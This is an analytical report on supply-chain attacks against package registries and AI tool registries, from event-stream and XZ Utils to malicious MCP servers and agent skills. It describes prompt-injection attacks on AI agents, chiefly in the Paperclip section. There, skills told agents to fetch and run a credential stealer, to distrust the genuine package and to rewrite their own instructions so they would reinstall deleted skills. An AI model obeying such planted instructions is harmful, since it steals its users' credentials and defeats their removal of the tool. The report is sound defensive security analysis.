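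Suppose, before any review, that the 30 tools come from ten publishers with three tools each, and that a publisher's tools always turn malicious together. The chance of at least one malicious tool falls from 14% to about 5%, but each incident involves three tools. If all 30 tools depend on the same package and turn malicious only when it does, the chance is 0.5%, but the company has 30 malicious tools at once. The average number of malicious tools per year is 0.15 in all three cases. For a company with closely linked tools, the 14% figure therefore overstates the chance of an incident and understates its severity.

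How much protection an 80% catch rate provides also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If an attacker can submit five different malicious versions, each with an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 67%. Attackers may do better if they can test their code against the same scanner before submitting it.

Any measured rate that replaces the invented 0.5% needs to account for repeated events. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) compounded the daily rate of changes to records in the official MCP Registry and predicted that 35.8% of servers' records would change within 30 days. The measured share was 11.9%, because a small group of servers accounted for most of the changes. A count of malicious releases could mislead in the same way if one attacker published ten bad versions of a single tool.

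### Does a listing give false assurance?

Errico and colleagues argued in November 2025 that the official registry may make users less safe by giving them a "false sense of security". Users may take a listing as a sign that someone has vetted the code. They added that ordinary users may think of installation as connecting their assistant to Slack, when they are running a stranger's program with their own permissions.

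The paper offers this as a possibility and does not measure what registry users believe, but research on older trust marks makes it plausible. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites early studies of web assurance seals, the badges websites display to reassure visitors. Those studies found that users commonly relied on the seals too much and misunderstood what they meant.

The Model Context Protocol's registry overview says the namespace system provides "trust and accountability", but the registry's terms of service disclaim any guarantee of safety and recommend that users evaluate each server themselves. People who find a tool through a marketplace may never see that warning.

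Errico and colleagues go further and conclude that a listed server is no more trustworthy than any other community package. They are right about the safety of the code, but they undervalue what an ownership check achieves.

The check hinders direct impersonation. A stranger can publish a server with "slack" somewhere in its name, but can't publish under `com.slack` without controlling the company's domain. A careful user or a marketplace can therefore recognise a lookalike by its namespace. Without the check, a false listing could have the same full name as the real one.

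Proof of ownership also helps investigators after an attack. If Larkfield's server turns out to be malicious, they can look up everything else under the same namespace and warn the users of those tools. The namespace may not lead them to a person, since a GitHub account need not reveal who owns it. If the attacker stole the publisher's credential, the namespace leads them to the victim, who can cancel the credential and publish a clean version.

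Blocking also depends on identity. In the invented calculation, an attacker with five attempts had a 67% chance of getting a malicious version past review. If the registry bans the publisher after the first detected attempt, the chance falls to 20% for each identity. An attacker can open another free GitHub account or buy another cheap domain, but the new identity starts with none of the old one's users. A ban therefore does the most damage to an attacker who has spent months building a following, as Larkfield did.

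A ban also depends on the marketplaces that copy the registry's records. In the GitHub discussion *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a participant concluded that the registry and its marketplaces share responsibility for keeping the system clean.

### An open registry with review downstream

The registry's founders deliberately left code review to others, though perhaps not permanently. Tadas Antanavicius, one of the maintainers, told Socket, a software security company, that the project would postpone code scanning and measures against tool poisoning until after the first release. A central review would have required the maintainers to fetch and examine packages from several other services.

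There is a good case for this arrangement, because compulsory review of tens of thousands of servers would delay every update, including security fixes. Companies can also add their own checks. According to the registry's launch announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), companies with strict security requirements were expected to run private registries that take their data from the public one.

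Some review happens downstream. Docker (2025) announced audits, publisher trust levels and a link from each server it builds to an exact version of its source code. OX's statement that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent of the malware scanner Google ran for Android apps in 2012 is therefore too broad, though it may be true of the five registries OX studied.

The quality of downstream review is a more serious problem. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky. The researchers judged these warnings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A marketplace would gain little from scanning if it ignored the existing scanners' warnings, but blocking every server they flagged would leave it with almost nothing to offer.

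An open registry is still a reasonable foundation, because a marketplace can add review to it but can't easily recover tools that a central gatekeeper has kept out. That review helps users only if their marketplace reviews each update and delivers the version it reviewed. If a marketplace only copies the registry's records, its users get proof of who controls a name but have to judge the code themselves.

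## Earlier compromises of packages and browser extensions

Trusted software turned malicious through updates long before AI tool registries existed. The five cases below began differently: a volunteer handed over a package, a developer sold a browser extension, an email domain expired, a contributor spent years earning trust, and attackers stole publishers' credentials. Three of the five involved npm or PyPI, from which AI assistants now fetch many MCP servers.

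### event-stream: a package handed to a stranger

event-stream is a JavaScript package for handling data that arrives piece by piece. In 2018 it had about 1.5 million downloads a week, and more than 1,500 other packages depended on it. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, reconstructed how it turned malicious. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 npm packages. In August or early September 2018 a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to help maintain event-stream and to add a function that another user had requested in 2015. Tarr accepted and gave right9ctrl full rights to publish the package. The attack then took four steps:

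1. right9ctrl made harmless improvements, such as new examples and an updated readme, and released version 3.3.5.
2. On 9 September right9ctrl added a new dependency called `flatmap-stream` and released version 3.3.6. The setting accepted any compatible version of `flatmap-stream` from 0.1.0 upwards.
3. right9ctrl removed the dependency again and released version 4.0.0. The newest version of event-stream was therefore clean, but projects that accepted only updates within version 3 still received 3.3.6.
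4. On 5 October version 0.1.1 of `flatmap-stream` appeared with hidden malicious code. New installations of event-stream 3.3.6 fetched it automatically, although event-stream itself had not changed.

The code targeted only Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app. The attacker had encrypted most of it with Copay's package description as the key, so it did nothing in other projects. When Copay's developers built a public release, the code altered a file in a barcode library the app used, which put the theft program in the finished app. On a customer's device, the program searched for accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole their private keys. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), Copay's developers first said that no public release contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did. Arvanitis and colleagues report that the attack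 directly affected several users.

Developers discovered the attack because the malicious code called an outdated encryption function, which made Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) print a warning. On 29 October a developer reported the warning to the makers of nodemon, another tool. Three weeks later a second user, Ayrton Sparling, traced it to event-stream and reported the problem, and npm removed the malicious versions on 26 November. The security company Snyk says the dependency went undetected for two and a half months, which counts from its addition in September. The malicious code was available for 52 days.

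Arvanitis and colleagues also considered whether common defences would have caught the attack. A scanner that reads code would have found mostly encrypted text, and one that runs code would have detected nothing unusual unless it reproduced Copay's release build. A reviewer who read the project's public source on GitHub would have missed the attack because the malicious version existed only on npm. The researchers thought that a sandbox around the individual library would probably have worked, since `flatmap-stream` did not need to access any files.

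### The Great Suspender: a browser extension sold

The Great Suspender was a free Chrome extension with about two million users that froze inactive tabs to save memory. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, transferred the GitHub repository and the right to publish the extension in the Chrome Web Store to a new owner. Oemcke mentioned a purchase when announcing the transfer but did not identify the buyer. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) describes the events that followed from the viewpoint of a user who helped investigate.

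The buyer first made small changes that gave the extension a reason to request permission to intercept web traffic. In October the store began offering a new version that did not match the public source code and had no list of changes. This version downloaded a script from an outside domain and ran it. The script was disguised as Open Web Analytics, a legitimate program for measuring website traffic, and the server sent a harmless copy to anyone who opened the address directly. The investigators suspected advertising fraud and feared that the script also collected passwords and login cookies, but they could not confirm either.

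McConnell learned of the update only because this extension warned users before it updated; most extensions update silently. Microsoft's Edge browser had flagged the extension as malware by 23 November, according to *The Great Suspender* (2021), a case report from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The owner then released version 7.1.9 without the suspicious code but kept the permission to intercept traffic, so a later update could have restored the attack. Most users never received version 7.1.9. McConnell attributes this to the October release, which had apparently switched off automatic updates.

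Google did not act until 4 February 2021, a month after news outlets covered the problem. McConnell blames the delay partly on understaffing at Google and partly on how users reacted. People who discovered the malware complained, installed a safe copy and stopped following the discussion, while newer posts pushed their warnings out of sight.

When Google did act, it removed the extension from every user's browser. Many people lost their suspended tabs, but they no longer had to learn about the malware and delete it themselves. Neither the official MCP Registry nor ClawHub documents a similar ability to remove installed copies.

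The same thing happened to the extensions Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender. Their developer, Hugo Xu, could not keep up with the work and sold both to a group of developers he did not name. The new owners immediately began collecting personal data from Nano Defender's more than 200,000 users.

### ctx: a lapsed email domain

The Python package ctx had received no new version since December 2014, but it still had about 1,600 downloads a day in 2022. Its owner's PyPI account used an email address at a domain that had expired. Anyone who registered the domain could receive the owner's email, including a link to reset the password. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project*, PyPI's own incident report, gives the times in UTC:

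- **14 May 2022, 18:40:** someone registers the expired domain.
- **18:52:** the new holder of the domain resets the account's password.
- **19:18:** the first malicious version appears on PyPI.
- **21 May:** the original 2014 files disappear from PyPI, and more malicious versions follow.
- **24 May, 10:07:** PyPI removes the project and freezes the account, after several people report the takeover.

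The account had no second login factor, such as a code from a phone, so the password was enough to log in. The new code collected a program's environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords and cloud access keys, and sent them to an outside server.

PyPI estimated that its servers delivered 27,000 copies of the malicious versions of ctx, but this figure overstates the number of victims. Most of the increase in downloads came from mirrors, which copy new PyPI releases automatically, and requests from ordinary installation programs did not rise. Only one other PyPI project listed ctx as a dependency. The web security company PortSwigger reported that the person responsible claimed to have deleted all the data.

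The incident report recommends pinning a version and checking its hash. One malicious file used the original version number, 0.1.2, with only a build number added, and appeared four minutes after the original files disappeared. A project that had pinned version 0.1.2 without a hash might therefore have installed it. PyPI (2025) has since stopped treating email addresses at expired domains as verified.

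### XZ Utils: trust built over years

XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools found in most versions of Linux. In early 2024 it contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran it. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the backdoor became active when OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to a machine remotely, loaded the XZ library. An attacker could then run any code on that machine.

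The backdoor came from an authorised maintainer who used the name Jia Tan. The security company Duo found years of contributions from the account, which suggests that the person or group behind it had patiently built a reputation. *XZ Backdoor*, a timeline on the blogging site Steemit, dates the final stages. In November 2022 the longtime maintainer, Lasse Collin, added Jia Tan to the project's address for bug reports. Jia Tan first published a release alone in March 2023. In July Jia Tan turned off part of an automated test that might have exposed the later changes, and the backdoored versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, followed in February 2024.

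Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident on 28 March while investigating why OpenSSH had become slow on a test version of the Debian operating system. According to *XZ Backdoor Attack*, by the security vendor Xygeni, other clues included errors from a program that checks how software uses memory.

Freund found the backdoor early enough to prevent most of the harm. The malicious versions had reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives new software continuously, and test editions of several other Linux systems. The news site TechTarget reported that Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Ubuntu and Amazon Linux did not contain them. LWN wrote early on that nobody appeared to have used the backdoor. If the major systems had adopted version 5.6 before Freund noticed the delay, an attacker could have broken into a large share of the world's servers.

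The Jia Tan account also created and signed the malicious release files, so their signatures were valid.

### Stolen accounts and the Shai-Hulud worm

An attacker can avoid years of preparation by stealing the login of someone users already trust. In July 2025, attackers set up a fake PyPI website that appeared to work normally because it passed each request on to the real one. PyPI (2025) reports that they created two access tokens, which let a program publish without a password, and then uploaded two releases of num2words, an existing Python package. PyPI compared the attack to a recent one on npm, in which attackers used stolen logins to put malware into popular packages.

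Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, automated this kind of theft. It is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes the usual sequence from cases handled by Sygnia, an incident response company:

1. Attackers trick the maintainer of a widely used package into giving up a login, or exploit a weakness in the automated system that publishes the package.
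2. They release a malicious version through the maintainer's normal publishing system.
3. The package's installation script runs the worm on the computer of anyone who installs that version.
4. The worm searches the computer for passwords, cloud keys and publishing tokens.
5. With a stolen publishing token, the worm can infect the packages of its new victim, and the cycle starts again.

One infected machine can hold credentials for many packages, so the Shai-Hulud worm can spread much faster than a person could spread it by hand. On 11 May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP released a new variant, Mini Shai-Hulud. Within five hours the group published more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI*. Some of the packages were from the French AI company Mistral AI.

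The first waves relied on stolen developer credentials, according to the software company Cloudsmith. *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026) explains that the May variant took over automated jobs on GitHub and used them to obtain valid publishing tokens. This is a particular concern for AI tools because the official MCP Registry also accepts identity tokens from GitHub Actions. An attacker who controlled a publisher's automated jobs might be able to both publish the package and list a new MCP server version. Walton adds that the worm changed the settings of Claude Code and Visual Studio Code to survive a restart.

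TeamPCP released the worm's source code in mid-May, and other attackers soon made their own versions. SecurityWeek, a news site, reports that attacks in early June infected 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. On 8 June, attackers used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of six established Python packages for biology research, all in less than a minute. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* says that the company quarantined all six within 30 minutes. The JavaScript program that the attackers had included in the Python packages was an obvious clue.

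Zorz reports that a variant used in the June attacks also hit PyPI packages aimed at MCP users and searched for the keys of AI coding assistants. VPNCentral's *New Shai-Hulud Wave Hits PyPI Packages Used by MCP and Bioinformatics Developers* (2026), which relies on research by Socket, likewise says the malware looked for the settings of AI developer tools.

It is less clear whether any of these MCP packages were ever trustworthy. SecuriTricks' *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* (2026) describes 23 newly found packages as imitations of biology tools, AI frameworks and popular libraries. If the MCP-themed packages were among those 23, they were malicious from the start, unlike the six biology packages. The June attacks are good evidence that criminals want the credentials of people who use AI tools, but weaker evidence that they hijacked an established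 MCP server.

New waves continued through the summer. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages, which together had two billion monthly installs. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count, from the security company Aikido. The install figure measures the packages' popularity, and the number of people who received an infected version would be far lower if npm removed those versions quickly.

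In September, Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud program in four more npm releases. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that it had got past npm's malware scanning. Cleanup can also fail. Sygnia handled cases in which companies had published infected packages and also used them internally, so they risked reinfecting themselves when they restored their systems.

### How an ownership check would have fared

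An ownership check would have passed in all five cases, because the person or program that released the malicious version held valid publishing rights or credentials. The cases differ greatly in how long the attacker waited and how long the harmful version lasted.

| Case | Why the check would pass | From control to harmful release | From harmful release to discovery or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
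| event-stream | Tarr had granted publishing rights | One to two months | 52 days |
| The Great Suspender | The buyer owned the store listing | About four months | About four months |
| ctx | The attacker held the email domain and the account | 26 minutes | Ten days |
| XZ Utils | Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer | About 11 months after Jia Tan's first solo release | One to two months |
| Shai-Hulud | The worm used valid credentials | No waiting needed | 30 minutes for six packages in June 2026 |

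Whether the official MCP Registry's publisher check would stop Shai-Hulud depends on which credentials the attacker has. A stolen npm token alone would not be enough to pass it. According to TechRadar, ChainDrop's operators had compromised GitHub accounts, and with those they could have passed the check for any server listed under a victim's GitHub name.

A registry that looked for changes in control would have found more warning signs. event-stream and The Great Suspender had new maintainers. The ctx account became active again after more than seven years, on the same day someone registered its email domain. Like a changed domain key, such signs would justify a closer look at the next release without proving an attack. XZ Utils would have been the hardest to flag, because Jia Tan had been publishing harmless releases for almost a year.

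### Malicious packages from 2015 to 2019

Famous cases are a poor guide to how attackers usually work, because people remember the unusual ones. Ohm, Plate and colleagues studied malicious packages more systematically in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020). They searched security advisories, a vulnerability database and research blogs and found 469 malicious packages, excluding 59 that researchers had published as demonstrations. Registries usually delete malware, so the team looked for surviving copies in archives and mirrors. They recovered 174 packages, published between November 2015 and November 2019, and examined the code of each by hand.

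Most of the packages were malicious from the start. In 61% of cases, the attacker used typosquatting, giving a malicious package a name that resembles a popular one. The second most common method was to infect an existing package, often using stolen credentials. This can do more harm per attack because the package already has users.

On average, 209 days passed between a malicious package's publication and the first public report that it was malicious. The median was 67 days, so a minority of packages that went unreported for much longer raised the average. The longest gap was 1,216 days, for a version of `rpc-websocket`, an abandoned package that an attacker had taken over.

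The study also shows why a quick test can miss malware. Although 56% of the packages ran their malicious code during installation, 41% first checked a condition, such as the operating system or the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet. About half disguised their code.

Several biases affect these percentages. npm supplied 63% of the sample, and the team could recover only 29% of the malicious npm packages they had identified. The sample excludes undetected malware, so the true average lifetime could be longer. The researchers also traced 157 of the 174 packages to 21 groups that shared code or depended on one another. The largest group contained 36 packages, so a single prolific attacker could have a large effect on the results.

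### WordPress plugins bought or altered

WordPress is a program for building websites, and its plugins add features such as contact forms and online shops. Many site owners are not programmers, so they resemble people who add tools to an AI assistant more closely than npm's users do. In *Mistrust Plugins You Must* (USENIX Security 2022), Kasturi, Fuller and colleagues measured how often these plugins were malicious.

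The researchers worked with CodeGuard, a company that backs up its customers' websites every night, which gave them the files of 410,122 sites between July 2012 and July 2020. Their program, YODA, found each plugin, searched its code for 14 kinds of malicious behaviour and compared backups to work out when that behaviour had appeared. If the behaviour arrived with a new version or a new author, and the same code appeared on other sites, YODA attributed it to the marketplace that supplied the plugin. If it appeared only on one site that attackers had already entered, YODA attributed it to an infection on that site.

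To test YODA, the team examined the plugins on 120 sites by hand and found 84 malicious ones. YODA detected all 84 and wrongly flagged five others.

YODA found 47,337 malicious plugin installations on 24,931 sites, or about 6% of the sites in the full sample. Only 3,685 of these installations came from legitimate marketplaces. Another 40,533 involved plugins that malware had infected after the owner installed them, and 8,525 were pirated copies of paid plugins. (A plugin can fall into more than one of these groups.) The total is therefore a poor measure of how often marketplaces deliver malicious updates. The count of distinct plugins is more useful, and the researchers flagged 165 from the main marketplaces, or 0.38% of those in the sample.

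According to Kasturi and colleagues, most of the popular marketplace plugins that turned malicious did so through updates. They link many of these cases to a spammer who bought several WordPress plugins and added malicious code over four and a half years. Spam accounted for 3,452 of the 3,685 marketplace installations.

The code in these marketplace plugins was easy to read. None of it used the disguises that YODA looked for, and 2,379 of the spam installations contained explanatory comments. A competent reviewer checking each update would probably have caught it, but might have missed the encrypted code in event-stream. Reviewing updates therefore seems more valuable against ordinary criminals than the event-stream case alone would suggest.

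Few site owners noticed or dealt with the problem. Only 10.8% of the affected sites removed any malicious plugins, and 94.6% still had at least one when the study ended. Malicious plugins from legitimate marketplaces typically stayed on a site for 176 to 380 days. One reason was slow updating, as many owners did not install the clean version when a marketplace replaced a malicious one. Delaying updates protects users from new malicious versions but can also leave old ones installed.

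The sample came from CodeGuard's customers, who pay for backups and may take more care than other site owners, so the problem may be worse on other sites. YODA also relied partly on lists of known malicious web addresses, so it could miss attacks that used new ones.

A recent case shows that the sale of plugins remains a risk. According to a timeline published by Anchor.host, a buyer called "Kris" paid a six-figure sum in early 2025 for Essential Plugin, a business with more than 30 WordPress plugins. On 8 August 2025, the new owner released an update that contained a backdoor, but described the update only as a check for compatibility with a new version of WordPress. The backdoor stayed unused until 5 April 2026, when it began to deliver malicious content to websites. WordPress.org closed 31 of the plugins two days later.

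The backdoor served spam pages only to Google's search crawler, so site owners and visitors saw nothing wrong. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* points out that WordPress has no procedure for reviewing a change of ownership. Reviewers of the August update would have had eight months to find the backdoor before anyone used it.

### How far the comparison holds for AI tools

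A local MCP server published on npm or PyPI is an ordinary package, so it is open to the same attacks as earlier packages. Someone who stole its publishing token could alter it, as thieves did with num2words, and it could inherit malware from a dependency, as Copay did.

AI tools also depend on automatic updates at least as heavily as older software. In the Corelight tests that Zorz describes, one pinned MCP server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. Corelight also found that the recommended installation method for 23 of the 35 MCP servers it reviewed would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. A new malicious version of a dependency could therefore reach a user who had pinned the server itself, just as `flatmap-stream` 0.1.1 reached projects that used an unchanged version of event-stream.

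Frequent launches increase the danger. Copay's customers were exposed only after its developers had built and released a new version of the app. An assistant, by contrast, may start a server many times a day. On Corelight's machine, one server started 162 times in a week. Most of those launches reused stored files, but the launcher still built a fresh copy about every two days. When thousands of users' launchers check for new packages this often, a malicious release that is available for only a few hours is more likely to reach someone.

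In all five cases the attacker needed to run malicious code, whereas tool poisoning needs only a sentence that the model follows. Most of the defences that researchers considered for event-stream, such as code analysis and sandboxing a single library, would do little against such a sentence. Tool poisoning is less reliable than malicious code, however, because the model may ignore the instruction and a person who reads the tool's description may notice it. The code in `flatmap-stream` was unreadable without the key.

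The Great Suspender is a partial precedent for remote MCP servers, since its outside script could also change at any time and investigators could not tell what each user received. But browser makers could treat such scripts as an exception and forbid them, as Google did in Manifest V3, its newer rules for Chrome extensions, which ban running code loaded from a remote server. A tool registry can't adopt the same rule for remote MCP servers, because they work by running code on the operator's machine. It also can't rely on archived copies after an attack. Ohm and colleagues could study packages years later because some copies had survived, but a dishonest operator can replace a remote server's code and leave nothing to examine.

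Some users of AI tools are not developers, which is also true of browser extensions and WordPress plugins but not of npm packages. Developers discovered the event-stream and XZ Utils compromises by investigating a strange warning and a short delay. Someone who uses an assistant to sort email is unlikely to do that. In the WordPress study, nearly nine in ten affected sites removed none of their malicious plugins, which suggests what happens when most users lack these skills. Many MCP users are still programmers, so they may do better than WordPress site owners for now, but that advantage will shrink as marketplaces make installation easier for everyone else.

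The malicious code in event-stream went unnoticed for 52 days, and the code in XZ Utils for a month or two. In both cases, a developer found it by examining software on their own machine. Users of a remote server cannot do this, so the older cases are a better guide to how an attacker gains control of a trusted tool than to how quickly anyone would notice.

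## Malicious AI tools found in use

Since September 2025, users of AI assistants have encountered some tools that became harmful after an update and others that were harmful from the start. An email server on npm, a family of skills on skills.sh and Anthropic's Claude Code extension all had users before a harmful version appeared. Hundreds of skills on ClawHub and two fake cryptocurrency servers on GitHub seem to have been harmful when first posted.

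### postmark-mcp: an email server with a hidden recipient

Companies use Postmark to send email such as receipts and password resets. Postmark had written an MCP server and put its code on GitHub, but had not published the server on npm. In September 2025 someone else did, under the name `postmark-mcp`. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the publisher had copied Postmark's code, so the early versions worked. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of outgoing messages to the publisher. Postmark confirmed it had no part in the package.

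Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of a later version, 1.0.18. The hidden recipient was the only notable difference from version 1.0.15. The server had two tools for sending email, and only the tool for ordinary messages, not the one for templates, added the hidden recipient. Koi's statement that the server copied every email is therefore slightly too broad.

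The extra address did not appear in the tool's definition, the inputs a user might approve, or the confirmation the server returned.

The tool's clean versions could have been public for only about two days, based on the reported dates, although Koi writes of a tool that can be legitimate "for months" and says that developers were recommending this one to their teams. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and found the package gone from npm by 25 September. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* also dates the malicious update to 17 September. Snyk's opening sentence instead gives 25 September, the date of its article, which contradicts its own timeline. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms that the harm began with version 1.0.16.

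The publisher therefore released about fifteen clean versions in two days, which can look like a long history in a list of releases. The number is better evidence of how quickly an attacker can make a project look established than of how much trust the package had built, although both Koi and Postmark cite it as a sign of that trust.

The only download figure for estimating how many people used the package is Koi's count of 1,500 a week. The package was public for ten days at most, so at that rate it would have had little more than 2,000 downloads. Some of those came before the malicious version was released, and some probably came from mirrors and security scanners.

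Koi used the same count to estimate the damage. It assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads, or 300 organisations, were in active use and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi calls this a guess. The calculation treats every download as a separate organisation, but one developer can produce many downloads by restarting an assistant or updating through several versions. No source gives a count of confirmed victims.

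The publisher needed an npm account, but npm did not require any link between the name "postmark" and the company. The package's description file, reproduced by Snyk, has no `mcpName` field, so version 1.0.18 would have failed the official MCP Registry's package check. The publisher could easily have added the field and listed the server under a personal GitHub namespace, but not under one based on Postmark's domain.

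A check on the publisher would probably have been reassuring. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Snyk found 31 other npm packages under the same account. Koi could not determine why the publisher added the hidden recipient.

**Discovery and removal.** Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed. Koi wrote to the publisher, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm about eight days after the malicious version appeared. This stopped new downloads, but Koi and Snyk warned that installed copies would continue to forward email until users removed them.

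### Paperclip: skills that turned malicious after six days

Paperclip is an AI tool whose code is public on GitHub and includes a set of skills for agents. In July 2026 an attacker copied the whole project and listed the copied skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the attack:

- **2 July:** the attacker registers a domain and a GitHub organisation with names close to Paperclip's, then copies the project's code.
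- **5 July:** the first installs appear on skills.sh, including 2,264 for one skill. The skills are still unchanged copies of the real ones.
- **6 July:** the attacker adds malicious code to the copied Paperclip program but leaves the text of the skills clean.
- **11 July:** the attacker adds a malicious set-up guide in seven places among the skills. The family reaches eighth place on the registry's list of trending skills, with 46,600 installs across six skills.
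- **30 July:** the attacker adds another trigger, which runs when someone installs the copied program.
- **2 August:** Vercel and GitHub remove the skills, listings and repositories, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

The attacker used the set-up guide to instruct the agent to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The skills' main files described ordinary tasks, such as planning work or managing agents, and referred the agent to the guide if Paperclip was not yet running. A reviewer who read only the main files would have found nothing harmful. Skill authors often split material this way because an agent works better when it loads only the text it needs.

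The skills also referred to one another, so a skill with no malicious text of its own could lead an agent to the guide. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported version of Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine package. An agent has little reason to doubt such claims when they appear in the instructions it is following.

The downloaded program searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys, including cloud accounts, code repositories and the settings of AI coding tools. It then sent what it found to the attacker. Because the program came from the attacker's server each time, the attacker could replace it without changing the skills.

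skills.sh identifies a skill by its GitHub organisation, repository and name. The attacker controlled the organisation `getpaperclipai`, so an ownership check would have passed before and after 11 July. Paperclip's real organisation is `paperclipai`. A user could have noticed the difference only by knowing the right name or following a link from Paperclip's own site.

By the start of August, the install counters for the family totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs stresses that these are not unique users and says it does not know how many people were victims. The individual counters stood near 300,000, so a person who installed the whole family may have been counted about six times. The number of people would be lower still if some installs were repeats or came from automated systems.

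One skill had more than 2,000 installs three days after the attacker created the account, which is surprisingly high for an unknown organisation. Zenity Labs does not report whether the attacker inflated the counts, but higher counts would have moved the skills up the trending list. Installing a skill also did not cause harm by itself. The agent had to open and follow the set-up guide, or someone had to install or run the copied program. The install count is therefore good evidence that the listing was prominent, but it does not reliably show how many machines the attacker reached.

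Taking down the listings did not remove the skills from users' machines. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that anyone who had installed a skill had to remove it by hand, and that copies of the instructions could survive in other repositories. Deleting a skill may not always be enough, because the same research found one that directed the agent to rewrite its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill after a user deleted it.

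### The same attacker on PyPI

The attacker also published two Python packages on PyPI. `browser-use-headless`, which imitated Browser Use, another popular AI tool, appeared on 13 July, and `paperclip-ai` appeared on 20 July. Both were malicious from their first upload and contained a program that stole credentials. According to Zenity Labs, defenders spotted the first package in under two hours and the second within one hour. The malicious skills had been public for three weeks before Zenity Labs found them.

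The attacker, month and purpose were the same in both cases, so the comparison suggests that people and programs were checking new PyPI packages closely, and that nobody was checking skills on skills.sh with similar success. Kamil Mańkowski, an independent researcher, reported both packages, and Amazon's security scanner also reported the first.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the registries. The packages contained the stealing program itself, which malware scanners are good at recognising, while the skills contained ordinary sentences that told an agent to fetch the program from elsewhere. The packages were also malicious from their first release, so the attack doesn't show whether PyPI's defenders would have caught a malicious update to a package that had already passed their checks.

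A third listing suggests that a skill did not need a clean start to escape notice on skills.sh. The attacker published a skill that told agents to install the fake Browser Use package. Its repository dates from 13 July, so the skill seems to have had little or no clean period, yet it was still online when Zenity Labs made its report in August. However, the difference between three weeks and two hours is based on only two packages from one attacker and a few skills, so it does not show how the two registries usually perform.

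On 20 July, a public database recorded the PyPI package `paperclip-ai` as malware. The Paperclip skills came from the same GitHub organisation but stayed on skills.sh for another 13 days. A registry that checked its publishers against existing malware records could have found the skills on 20 July without examining their text.

Downloads of both packages also continued until 26 July, nearly two weeks after the report on the first package. Some of these downloads may have come from researchers and automated copying.

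The second package had passed an identity check. The attacker published it through a GitHub Actions job, and PyPI accepted GitHub's signed token as proof of where the upload came from. The proof was genuine, but the job published a file the attacker had uploaded by hand instead of the repository's visible code. Anyone who followed the verified link from PyPI to GitHub would have read harmless decoy code that was not in the package.

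### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

Anthropic publishes an extension that connects Claude Code to code editors, and Cursor users could install it from Cursor's own marketplace. On 29 October 2026 an attacker replaced the genuine files there with altered ones. For users this was a malicious update to a trusted tool, but Anthropic had not released it and had done nothing wrong.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to a different company. Cursor had given Fireworks, an outside provider of AI training and inference, a key to some stored data, and Fireworks exposed the key. The attack then went through these stages:

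1. The attacker used the key to copy records of past sessions with Cursor's coding agents.
2. A small number of the records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. With these, the attacker entered several online services that Cursor used.
3. The data in those services included a credential for the marketplace's cache, a store of ready copies that lets the marketplace deliver extensions quickly.
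4. The attacker put altered copies of the Claude Code extension directly into the cache.

Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from Open VSX, which never held the malicious files. The attacker did not need to log in as Anthropic or pass any check at Open VSX, because the swap happened after those checks. The listing still named Anthropic as the publisher. An ownership check would have correctly confirmed that the extension was Anthropic's, but it would not have shown whether users received Anthropic's file. Comparing the cached file with Anthropic's original would have been more useful.

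According to Cursor's *Security notice* from the day of the attack, the altered extension collected details about the computer, added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for remote login, and tried to open a connection that would let the attacker in. The last step failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, but the extension left behind programs that retried the connection about once a minute.

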